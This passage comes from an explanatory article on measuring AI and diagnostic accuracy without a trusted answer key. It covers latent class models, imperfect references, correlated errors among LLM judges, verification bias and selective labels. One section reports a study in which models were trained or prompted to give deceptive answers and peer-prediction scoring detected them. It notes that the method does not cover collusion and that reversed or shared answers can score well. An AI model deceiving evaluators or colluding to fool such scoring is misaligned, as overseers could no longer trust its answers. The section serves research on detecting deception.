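2. Treat the guess as correct and estimate each reader's error rates. A said yes on 282 of the 399 "tumours" (70.7%) and on 43 of the other 601 scans (7.15%). B and C each said yes on 83.2% and 19.6%.
3. Use these rates to calculate the probability of a tumour for every pattern. For the 43 scans where only A said yes, a tumour has a weight of 0.399 × 0.707 × 0.168 × 0.168 = 0.0080, and no tumour has a weight of 0.601 × 0.0715 × 0.804 × 0.804 = 0.0278. The probability is 0.0080 ÷ 0.0358, or 22%.
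4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, counting each scan fractionally. The 43 scans now count as about 9.6 tumours and 33.4 healthy scans. Stop when the numbers no longer change.

For those 43 scans, the probability rises to 28% in the second round and 32% in the third, and eventually settles at 63%. The final estimates match the readers' true error rates. When only A says yes, the combined answer is yes, because A rarely raises a false alarm. The answer is also yes when only A says no. A weighted majority vote couldn't produce both results, since A's weight would have to be larger and smaller than B's and C's combined.

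The gain in correct labels is small, from 84.3% with the majority vote to 85.4%. The gain in counting tumours is larger. The majority vote finds 399 and the most probable labels give 442, but the probabilities add up to 500, which is correct. (These counts match the model exactly. With real data, the estimates would also contain sampling error.)

A second solution, in which "tumour" and "no tumour" are swapped and every reader is worse than chance, fits just as well. Starting from the majority vote avoids this solution. The version in *SkillAggregation* (2024) instead starts each reader at a random accuracy between 50% and 100%.

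Researchers now use the model to build AI datasets. *VGGSounder* (2025), a benchmark for models that process sound and video, used it to merge labels after fixing the answers for a trusted subset with five annotations per item. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used it to combine the labels of two language models, starting the estimates from 400 human labels. The pattern of agreement between only two sources on one set of items can't determine all the unknown error rates, so the results depend heavily on the human labels and on the assumption that the language models are usually right.

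According to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), Dawid-Skene beats majority voting when the sources have different error patterns. But as *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) notes, it ignores the difficulty of each item. A related model called GLAD includes it:

probability of a correct label = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*αβ*))

where *α* is the labeller's ability and *β* is how easy the item is. A labeller with *α* = 2 is right 88% of the time when *β* = 1 and 55% of the time when *β* = 0.1. Dawid-Skene also assumes a fixed set of classes. *AGORA* (2026), which combines ratings from LLM judges, shows that if quality is really continuous, part of the resulting loss remains however many items the evaluator collects.

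### Two tests in two populations

The three-reader example has seven unknowns: the share of scans with tumours and two error rates for each reader. The proportions of the eight patterns must add up to 100%, so seven of them are independent. With two readers, there are five unknowns but only three independent proportions, so many different sets of values fit the data.

The statisticians Hui and Walter found a way around this by applying both tests in two populations where the condition is not equally common. The second population adds one unknown (its own prevalence) and three independent proportions, which brings the totals to six proportions and six unknowns (two prevalences, two sensitivities and two specificities). One of the two tests can be an AI.

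Here is an invented example with 1,000 patients in each of two hospitals:

| | Both positive | Only test 1 | Only test 2 | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital X | 365 | 135 | 85 | 415 |
| Hospital Y | 81 | 99 | 89 | 731 |

Write *π* for a hospital's prevalence, *s* for a test's sensitivity and *f* for its false-alarm rate, which is 1 minus its specificity. A test's positive rate is *f* + *π*(*s* − *f*). Test 1 is positive in 50% of patients at X and 18% at Y, and test 2 in 45% and 17%. The differences are therefore

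(*π*X − *π*Y)(*s*1 − *f*1) = 0.32 and (*π*X − *π*Y)(*s*2 − *f*2) = 0.28

The two tests also agree on positives more often than chance would produce. At X the excess is 0.365 − 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.14, and at Y it is 0.081 − 0.18 × 0.17 = 0.0504. If errors are independent given the true state, this excess can only come from the mix of sick and healthy patients, and it equals *π*(1 − *π*)(*s*1 − *f*1)(*s*2 − *f*2). Dividing each excess by 0.32 × 0.28 removes the error rates:

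*π*X(1 − *π*X) ÷ (*π*X − *π*Y)² = 1.5625 and *π*Y(1 − *π*Y) ÷ (*π*X − *π*Y)² = 0.5625

The solution is a prevalence of 50% at X and 10% at Y. Test 1 then has a sensitivity of 90%, test 2 has a sensitivity of 80%, and both have a specificity of 90%. As before, there is a mirror-image solution in which the tests are worse than chance.

The design fails if the two prevalences are equal, because the second hospital then gives the same proportions as the first. It also assumes that each test is equally accurate in both hospitals, which is doubtful if one sees more advanced disease. Six proportions are just enough to find six unknowns, so no data are left over to check these assumptions.

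### Correcting a score when the reference's errors are known

If earlier research has measured the reference's sensitivity and specificity, the evaluator can correct a score with simple algebra. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, apply a method by Staquet and colleagues to 261 patients with HIV. The new test looked for precancerous changes in a sample of cells, and the reference was a biopsy with a sensitivity of 0.74 and a specificity of 0.91:

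| | Biopsy positive | Biopsy negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell test positive | 40 | 22 | 62 |
| Cell test negative | 22 | 177 | 199 |
| Total | 62 | 199 | 261 |

Taken at face value, the cell test found 40 of 62 cases, a sensitivity of 0.65. But the biopsy gives a positive result for 9% of healthy people. In a group with nobody ill, about 9% would have positive biopsies, and each ill person raises the expected count by the same amount (0.74 − 0.09). The number of positive biopsies above 9% is therefore proportional to the number of people who are ill, which gives

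corrected sensitivity = (positives on both tests − 0.09 × cell-test positives) ÷ (biopsy positives − 0.09 × all patients)

= (40 − 5.58) ÷ (62 − 23.49) = 0.89

The equivalent correction raises the specificity from 0.89 to 0.96. A method by Brenner lowers the sensitivity to 0.50 instead. In simulations with independent errors, Staquet's method recovered the true values, but Brenner's did not.

The result depends strongly on the biopsy's specificity, which came from another study. If the specificity were 0.95 instead of 0.91, the corrected sensitivity would be 0.75. If it were 0.88, the formula would give 1.06, which is impossible. The published 95% confidence interval, 0.79 to 0.95, leaves out this uncertainty. The method is also unreliable for conditions that affect less than 10% or more than 90% of people. In simulations with 1% prevalence, the average sensitivity estimate was in the trillions.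 The method also performed poorly when the two tests shared errors.

### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

*Peer prediction* scores answers by how much they help predict what other people say, without first working out which answer is correct. An informed person's answers help because they carry information about the world that also shapes other people's answers. Economists developed the method to encourage honest reports when nobody can check them.

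Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. Several participant models answer a question. One answer is the source and another is the target. A separate "expert" model, which can be much weaker, estimates the probability of the target's answer before and after reading the source's:

source's score = log P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

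A source scores log 2, or about 0.69, if reading it raises the probability from 20% to 40%, and −0.69 if reading it lowers the probability from 20% to 10%. Every participant takes a turn in each role, and its scores as a source determine its rank.

If all the models start with the same beliefs about how answers relate, honest answering is an equilibrium, meaning no model can expect to gain by being the only one to deceive. No other equilibrium gives a higher reward. Qiu and colleagues also prove an approximate version for models with different beliefs, provided there are enough participants and experts. However, another equilibrium can give the same reward as honesty. If every participant reversed its yes-or-no answers, the answers would predict each other just as well, as with the mirror-image solutions above.

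Qiu and colleagues ran their training experiment on 37,079 questions from 85 subjects, using the known answers only to measure accuracy. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer those with high peer-prediction scores. This second stage recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model had only 135 million parameters. It also worked better than training on the verdicts of an LLM judge with 7 billion parameters.

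The next test was whether scores could separate models told to answer honestly from copies told to deceive. LLM judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction worked better as the size gap grew, including when participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. In a separate test with Llama models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, larger models received higher scores.

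These results are encouraging for cases where no judge is as capable as the model under test, but they cover a fairly simple kind of deception, in which the deceptive models followed a prompt and didn't coordinate. The main theorems don't cover collusion, and a mistake that all the participants share can score highly because it is easy to predict. The scores also only rank models against each other, so they don't show what percentage of answers is right.

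### Expert judgement as the reference

The methods described so far assume that each item has one true answer. That is reasonable when diagnosing a tumour, but less so when judging which of two research ideas is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is a benchmark of such comparisons, in which a model reads two proposals for AI safety research and has to say which one experienced researchers prefer.

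Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 prompts. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5 and stated their confidence. Each proposal received ratings from four researchers, who scored it first alone and then after discussing it in pairs. When they worked alone, their preferences matched those of researchers in the other pair only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

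After the discussions, preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence agreed with those of researchers in the other pair 68% of the time. The other pair had not taken part in the same discussion, so two people persuading each other doesn't explain it alone. Across all confidence levels, agreement was 53% before discussion and 49% after. Agreement improved only when discussion was combined with the confidence filter.

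For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs where one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and scored the proposals at least two points apart. They used each proposal in at most ten pairs, which left 92 pairs. That researcher's preference became the reference answer, and the other researchers only checked it. A single researcher supplied 38 of the 92 answers. The reference answers therefore reflect consensus less than a majority vote would.

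Baig and colleagues estimate that human experts match the reference 77% of the time. For each proposal in a pair, they drew a score from a researcher who had not discussed it with the person supplying the reference answer, then checked whether the scores favored the same proposal as the reference. The estimate covers 85 pairs, excluding seven ties. It ranged from 70% to 82% depending on which pairs they dropped under the ten-pair limit. In the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals and preferred one, agreement was 83%.

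The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and most were close to chance. With 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

A model could score above 77%, because that figure measures agreement between the reference and the other researchers. Suppose every pair has a right answer, and the reference and the other researchers are equally accurate, with independent errors. Each would then be right about 87% of the time, because 0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77, and a perfect judge would score about 87%. A model could also score well by learning the preferences of the researcher who supplied 38 answers.

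A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement on the online forum LessWrong objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal. The schedule in the paper allowed 90 minutes of reading and 60 minutes of discussion for every 15 proposals, which matches this figure. More time might have removed some of the disagreement, but probably not all of it.

### When the disagreement is real

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted the reasons for disagreement:

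| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposals answer the prompt | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Misreadings and gaps in knowledge, together 26%, are errors that more care could correct. When researchers disagree about whether a technique will generalise, there is probably a correct answer, but nobody knows it yet. When they weigh importance and novelty differently, there may be no single answer, even with more time or better experts.

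One argument for keeping the whole distribution of labels is that reducing it to a single label can be arbitrary. If 60% of qualified people would prefer one proposal, a panel of five will choose the other by majority vote 32% of the time, so the "correct" answer may depend on who is on the panel. A single label also hides who disagreed. If a minority of readers consistently finds a type of message offensive, a majority vote will label every such message harmless.

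Forced labels also reward overconfidence. Suppose 60 of 100 readers call a sentence positive, one AI gives "positive" a probability of 60%, and another gives it 99%. Under squared error, where lower is better, the first AI scores 0.16 against the majority label and the second scores 0.0001. Averaged over the 100 readers' labels, the first scores 0.24 and the second 0.39, so the first AI does better.

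Many uses, though, need one answer. A doctor must decide whether to order a biopsy, and a laboratory has to choose which project to fund. When readers disagree about a tumour, they disagree about a fact, and a model that reproduces their 60–40 split reproduces their uncertainty, which may be greater than necessary. Some of the variation is error, and a benchmark that preserved it would reward a model for predicting which proposals people misread.

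Estimating a distribution also takes many raters. If three of four raters choose the same answer, the 95% confidence interval for that answer's share in the wider population runs from about 19% to 99%. The distribution also depends on whom the evaluator recruited. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that their ten researchers may not represent the field.

One solution is to keep only the pairs where people are most likely to have a clear preference. This makes the reference more stable, but the score applies only to unusually clear choices, and a model that handles those well may not help with close ones. Evaluators can avoid some of this loss by storing each person's label, confidence and reasons, then calculating a single label when a decision requires one. If they store only the single label, they can't recover the disagreement behind it.

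## When sources agree because they share errors

Voting, composite tests and latent class models all treat agreement between sources as a sign that they are right. This assumes that each source is right more often than chance and that the sources' errors are independent. If both assumptions hold, several sources that give the same answer are very probably right.

Sources need to be better than chance because agreement between people who are guessing is not evidence that they are right. Three people who answer yes-or-no questions by tossing coins will all agree a quarter of the time, and half of the answers they agree on will be wrong.

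The accuracy of a majority vote depends partly on how often the judges err on the same questions. Suppose three judges are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 51.2% of questions and exactly two on 38.4%, so the majority is right on 89.6%. If they are all wrong on the same questions, the majority is right on 80%, no better than one judge. If exactly two judges are wrong whenever any judge is wrong, the majority is right on only 70%. If no two judges ever err on the same question, the majority is always right. An evaluator who knows only that each judge is right 80% of the time can conclude only that the majority's accuracy is between 70% and 100%.

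When independent judges are unanimous, they are right 98.5% of the time, compared with 80% for judges who make identical errors. But independent judges are unanimous on only 52% of questions, while judges who make identical errors are unanimous on all of them. An evaluator who sees the judges' answers but doesn't know the correct ones might therefore trust the worse panel more.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

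Software engineers have relied on the same argument. In *N-version programming*, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and a system runs all the versions and uses the majority's output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

Students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of inputs.

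If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once. Some programmers had made the same mistake. For example, four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when precision is limited.

Critics blamed the way the students had developed the programs. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, replied that the critics' own experiments had never tested for independence, and that a NASA-led study of 20 other programs had also rejected it. They added that programs can fail together without sharing a fault. Apparently unrelated faults, sometimes in different parts of the code, caused failures on the same inputs.

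Voting still helped. The reply gives an average failure rate of about 700 per million inputs for single programs and 40 per million for groups of three. If the failures had been independent, the rate for groups of three would have been about 1 per million.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Two or more of their 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, when 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed, while the other 5,452 failed about 416 times each, slightly more than the average single program. Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification,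 whereas Knight and Leveson had not thought ambiguity caused the shared failures in their experiment.

### How many independent votes a panel is worth

A common way to express shared error is the *effective number of votes*, the number of independent judges whose average error would vary as much as the panel's. Write *φ* (phi) for the correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the judges are always wrong on the same items. If *k* judges' errors each have variance *v* and every pair has correlation *φ*, the variance of their average is *v*(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*) ÷ *k*. For *n* independent judges it is *v* ÷ *n*. Setting the two equal gives

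*n* = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this to nine LLM judges from seven model families. The judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer for each of the 1,000 items was the most common answer among 100 people. The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the total above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

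The formula assumes that the judges have similar error rates and that every pair is about equally correlated. To check the second assumption, Kohli did a calculation that doesn't rely on it and got 2.16.

The effective number also doesn't determine how often the majority is right. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time, with a correlation of 0.25 between every pair, which gives them an effective number of two. The majority is right on 92% of questions if the judges are always wrong either alone or all together, but on only 76% if they are always wrong either alone or in groups of exactly two.

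Evaluators with some known answers should therefore measure the majority's accuracy directly. Kohli's panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member on 71.8%. In a simulation where the judges' errors were independent, the panel was right on about 94%. On two other datasets, the panel did worse than its best member. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. More elaborate ways of combining the votes, including a latent class model, recovered at most 11% of the shortfall.

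A larger panel did no better. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used the same three datasets and found that 32 judges from ten providers were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 independent votes. All 32 disagreed with the human label on 38, 8 and 4 of the 1,000 items in the three datasets. If their errors were independent, far fewer than one such item would be expected. The count depends on what the panel is used for. The panel was worth between 2.3 and 3.8 people when measured by how closely its votes reproduced the full spread of human answers.

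### The same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models choose the same wrong answer. They used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 71 models and 14,042 questions and the other with 349 models and 12,032 questions. When two models were both wrong on the first leaderboard, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. On the second, the figures were 42.3% and 12.7%. Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

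The random baseline is low because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute, because two good models that both answer a wrongly keyed question correctly are counted as sharing an error. Such questions make up a larger share of a good model's apparent errors than of a poor one's.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. Models got credit for errors they shared with the key, so the method overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one that supplied it. The method also understated the accuracy of stronger models.

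Evaluators with different designs can still make the same errors. *Decision models* return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text, while LLM judges usually reason before they answer. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave two decision models and three LLM judges the same grading criteria for essays, dialogues and other texts. From each of seven datasets, they then took the 12 errors about which one decision model, Jev, was most confident. On these 84 errors, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96.0%. For the errors of the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the share was 86.5%.

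If every judge is too strict, they will often give the same wrong grade, so Rao and Callison-Burch calculated how often each LLM judge gave that grade to other texts with the same criterion and human label. From these rates, they expected the judges to repeat Jev's wrong grades 50.3% of the time and the Decider's 47.9% of the time. The Decider's result had an exception in a set of learner essays, where the LLM judges were wrong in all 36 verdicts but repeated the Decider's exact grade no more often than expected. In 20 cases they graded more harshly than the Decider.

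The human labels may also be wrong. Where several people had rated the texts, the raters disagreed on 62 of the 72 items behind Jev's most confident errors. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings that a narrow vote among the raters went against.

Shared errors limit the benefit of using one model to back up another. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a system in which a decision model answers first and passes its uncertain cases to an LLM judge. With the cheaper LLM judges, the system was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, even with the best possible cut-off for uncertainty, though it often cut costs by more than half.

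### Hard items and shared misconceptions

Errors can cluster even if the judges have nothing in common, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and three judges are each right on 95% of the easy ones and 65% of the hard ones, with independent errors within each half. Each judge is right 80% of the time overall. Across all questions, any two judges are both wrong on 6.25%, instead of the 4% expected if their errors were independent overall. The majority is right on 85.6%, instead of the 89.6% expected under the same assumption.

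The cause of the lost accuracy makes no difference to someone relying on this panel's vote, but it determines whether adding judges would help. These judges are better than chance even on hard questions, so a large enough panel would get nearly everything right. If the judges instead shared a misconception that made most of them wrong on certain questions, a larger panel would be wrong on those questions more consistently.

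Kohli tried to separate difficulty from other causes of shared error by grouping items according to how much the 100 people disagreed about them, then shuffling each judge's errors within the groups. This preserves the effect of difficulty and removes any other link between the judges. The average correlation between judges' errors fell from 0.391 to 0.060, so difficulty of this kind explains little of the original correlation. But this method would not account for items that are easy for people and hard for language models. Li and colleagues say that their comparison cannot separate difficulty from other causes of shared error.

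### Counting shared contradictions

All these measurements need reference answers, which an evaluator may not have. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how to detect some shared errors without reference answers. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", and ask two models about each claim separately. Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so if both models accept both claims, the evaluator knows they have both accepted a false one, even without knowing which it is. Gorbett and colleagues call the fraction of pairs where this happens the *consistency floor*, because the true rate of shared error can't be lower.

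The actual rate of shared error can be higher than the floor. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs, each containing a true claim and a false claim that contradicts it, and both models accept the false claim in 10 pairs. In 6 of those, both also accept the true claim, so the floor is 6%. In the other 4, both reject the true claim. Each model's answers are then consistent and look the same as those of two models that are both right, so analyzing the verdicts alone can't reveal these 4 errors.

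Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models. When the models answered yes or no directly, the floor captured 71% to 98% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset, partly because the models answered yes too often. With that bias corrected, the floor captured 30% to 78%. They also trained *probes*, simple classifiers that judge a claim from a model's activations. The probes were trained on both claims in each pair, so they seldom gave contradictory judgments on a pair, and the floor captured only 5% to 39% of their shared errors on three of the four datasets.

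A low floor is therefore poor evidence that two models rarely share errors, especially if their developers trained them to be consistent. The method also works only if the claims in each pair contradict each other. If both claims are true, two models that correctly accept both will be counted as sharing an error.

### Sources that fail for different reasons

Agreement can still be useful evidence when sources share some errors. If two judges are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, an answer they agree on is right 94% of the time if their errors are independent, 87% with the correlation Kohli measured, and 80% if their errors are identical. Agreement is strongest as evidence when the sources have different causes of error. A radiologist may miss a tumour because it is too faint on the scan, and a pathologist may miss one by misreading the cells. If both report a tumour, it is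 hard to find a single explanation for both being wrong. But the causes may overlap more than they seem to, since a very small tumour is harder to see on a scan and harder to hit with a biopsy needle.

Using models from different companies is a weak way to get different causes of error. With one type of probe, Gorbett and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Yet the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose slightly. For two models that wrongly accept a share *p*₁ and *p*₂ of false claims, with correlation *ρ* between those errors,

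share both accept = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two sources each have a 20% error rate, reducing the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share of items they both get wrong from 9.8% to 8.2%. Reducing both error rates to 15% and leaving the correlation at 0.36 lowers it to 6.8%.

A better approach is to measure how often sources fail together on items with known answers. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) do this for programs written by 12 language models in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. If one program fails *F*₁ of *T* tests and another fails *F*₂, they should share about *F*₁*F*₂ ÷ *T* failures if they fail independently. For example, programs that fail 10 and 20 of 100 tests should share about 2 failures, and 6 would be more than three standard deviations above that. Nogueira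 and colleagues analyse ordinary tests and edge cases separately, so that a few very hard tests don't make the failures look dependent.

Combining different models reduced the overlap in failures but left it far above what independence predicts. A vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt.

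Measuring how much judges' errors overlap can also guide the choice of judges. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges, then replaced two that made similar errors with less accurate ones. Panel accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, although they chose and tested the new panels on the same items.

An evaluator can also test a suspected cause by changing it. If faint images explain why a radiologist and an AI miss the same tumours, sharper scans of the same patients should remove many of the shared errors. If the two still miss the same tumours, their shared errors have some other cause.

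The main practical difficulty is that good sources make few errors to compare. Two sources that are each wrong on 5% of 200 items should share 0.5 errors on average if their errors are independent and about 1.5 if the correlation is 0.1, so finding one shared error, or none, does little to show which is true. With 2,000 items, the expected numbers are 5 and 14.5, far enough apart to distinguish.

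## Knowing the correct answer for only some cases

To measure how often two sources fail together, an evaluator needs items with known answers, but often has them for only part of a test set. These known answers are a partial reference.

Whether a score on the verified cases also holds for the rest depends on how those cases came to be verified. If the evaluator chose them at random, they differ from the rest only by chance. Often, though, the AI's output, a human decision or the passage of time determines which cases get verified. Doctors may biopsy only the patients an AI has flagged, a bank finds out whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, and a forecast for 2030 stays unverified until the event happens or the year ends.

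### Verification bias

Suppose an automatic checker looks for errors in 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. It flags 100 outputs, 80 of them wrong, and misses the other 20 wrong ones. Its detection rate is therefore 80%. The evaluator doesn't know this, and has people review all the flagged outputs but only a random 90 of the 900 unflagged ones:

| | Outputs | Reviewed | Found wrong | Estimated total wrong |
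|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 900 | 90 | 2 | 20 |

Among the reviewed outputs, the checker caught 80 of 82 errors, or 98%. This overestimates its detection rate because reviewers looked at every output the checker flagged but only a tenth of the rest, a problem called *verification bias*. To correct for it, the evaluator divides each count by the probability of review. The 2 errors found among the unflagged outputs then count as 20, and the detection rate is 80 ÷ 100, or 80%. The same bias makes specificity look too low. The checker cleared 88 of the 108 correct outputs that people reviewed (81%), but 880 of all 900 correct outputs (98%).

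Medical researchers often have this problem with screening tests, and widely use a correction by Begg and Greenes. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with 500 hypothetical patients. Of 100 with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 50. Of 400 with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 5. Among patients with a biopsy, the scan's sensitivity is 50 ÷ 55, or 91%. The correction applies the rate of disease in each group's biopsies to the whole group:

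ill, with an abnormal scan = 100 × 50 ÷ 75 = 66.7

ill, with a normal scan = 400 × 5 ÷ 40 = 50

corrected sensitivity = 66.7 ÷ (66.7 + 50) = 57%

The specificity rises from 58% to 91%, so the scan now seems poor at finding disease and good at ruling it out, the reverse of how it seemed before. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a version for three screening tests.

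The correction assumes that only the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. If doctors used symptoms to choose which 40 patients with normal scans to biopsy, those 40 were probably more likely to be ill than the other 360, which would make the corrected sensitivity too low. Choosing cases at random, as in the checker example, avoids this problem.

Even with random selection, the result can depend on very few cases. Cronin and Vickers show that the corrected sensitivity would be 77% if the 40 biopsies had found disease in two patients, and 87% if they had found it in one. They also recalculated a published study of a test for cervical cancer, in which 122 of 435 women had the definitive examination. The study reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but a single missed case would have reduced it to 70%. The checker's 80% detection rate also depends on very few cases. With 2 errors in 90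 unflagged outputs, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate among unflagged outputs is about 0.3% to 7.8%, so the detection rate could be anywhere from 53% to 97%. An evaluator with time for more reviews should use it on unflagged outputs.

*OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design to audit a test of AI forecasters on past events. The test uses a filter to remove web pages that report anything after the forecast date. An AI model examined 10,000 search results that had passed the filter and labelled 137 as leaks. People confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in 1,000 of the other 9,863. Ma and colleagues adopt a leakage rate of 1.37%, but caution that the audit doesn't establish what share of leaks the model caught. Finding none in 1,000 is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.3%, or about 30 missed leaks among the 9,863. The model may therefore have caught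 only 82% of all the leaks.

A study can also verify everyone but use different methods for different people. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a study of lung scans for blood clots. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, only 57 had the definitive X-ray of the blood vessels. For the other 74, the researchers relied on whether evidence of a clot appeared later. If a study checks positive results with a better method than negative ones, both sensitivity and specificity will look too high.

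### Outcomes that depend on a human decision

*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes work with a small-loans company that wanted to know whether an AI could make its lending decisions. When a loan officer had approved an application that the AI would have refused, the company could look up whether the borrower repaid. When the officer had refused an application that the AI would have approved, there was no loan and so no outcome. This is called the *selective labels* problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained on such data learns how likely people are to repay given that a human chose to lend to them, rather than how likely applicants in general are to repay.

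Suppose an AI would approve 550 of 1,000 loan applications. Loan officers approved 450 of those 550, and 45 of the borrowers defaulted. The officers refused the other 100. If all 100 would have repaid, the AI's default rate is 45 ÷ 550, or 8%. If none would have, it is 145 ÷ 550, or 26%.

The officers may have refused the 100 for reasons that aren't in the file, such as something an applicant said in an interview. If so, the 100 might not have defaulted at the same 10% rate as the 450, which is the rate the Begg-Greenes correction would assign them. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives only a range for this situation. It gives a single estimate only if the recorded information accounts for which outcomes are missing and every kind of case has some chance of being observed.

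Differences between officers can help fill in the missing outcomes. If applications go to officers almost at random, some of the applicants a lenient officer approves will resemble those a strict officer refuses, and their outcomes are known. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) builds on this idea. The method can't help with applicants whom every officer would refuse. For them, the 2018 paper proposes treating the experts' consistent judgement as the correct answer, which works only if the experts don't all make the same mistake.

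A randomised trial can provide more information. Ben-Michael and colleagues, whose work D'Amour's article comments on, show how to compare human decisions made with and without AI advice. Suppose 2,000 loan applicants are split at random into two equal groups. Officers working alone make 600 loans to one group, and 540 are repaid. Officers with AI advice make 620 loans to the other, and 570 are repaid. Because of the random assignment, both groups contain about the same number of people who would repay, so the officers with advice wrongly refused about 30 fewer of them. This comparison doesn't require knowing how many applicants who would have repaid were refused in total by either set of officers. The trial can't give an exact answer for an AI deciding alone, because nobody acted on its decisions, but it can narrow the range of possible answers.

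### Worst-case bounds

The range of 8% to 26% for the AI's loans is an example of *worst-case bounds*. The evaluator calculates the score twice, counting all the unverified cases first as failures and then as successes. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 questions, somebody verifies 700 of the answers, and 600 of those are right. Accuracy on the verified answers is 86%. Overall accuracy is 60% if the 300 unverified answers are all wrong and 90% if they are all right.

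These bounds require no assumption about why answers went unverified, but they are often too wide to be useful. Their width equals the unverified share, so a larger test doesn't narrow them. With 10,000 questions and 7,000 verified answers, the range would still be 30 points wide.

An evaluator can narrow the range with an assumption. If the unverified answers are at least 50% accurate but no more accurate than the verified ones, overall accuracy is between 75% and 86%. Checking a few of the unverified answers at random is more convincing. If the evaluator checks 30 of the 300 and 15 are right, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy among the 300 is about 31% to 69%. That puts overall accuracy between 69% and 81%, which is less than half as wide as the original range.

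### Correcting an LLM judge with a random sample

An evaluator can also use *prediction-powered inference* (PPI), in which an LLM judge grades a large set of outputs and people grade a small random sample to measure the judge's average error.

Suppose the judge passes 82% of 10,000 outputs. On another 400, drawn at random from the same source, the judge passes 81% and people pass 73%. The judge is therefore about 8 points too generous:

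corrected pass rate = 82% − (81% − 73%) = 74%

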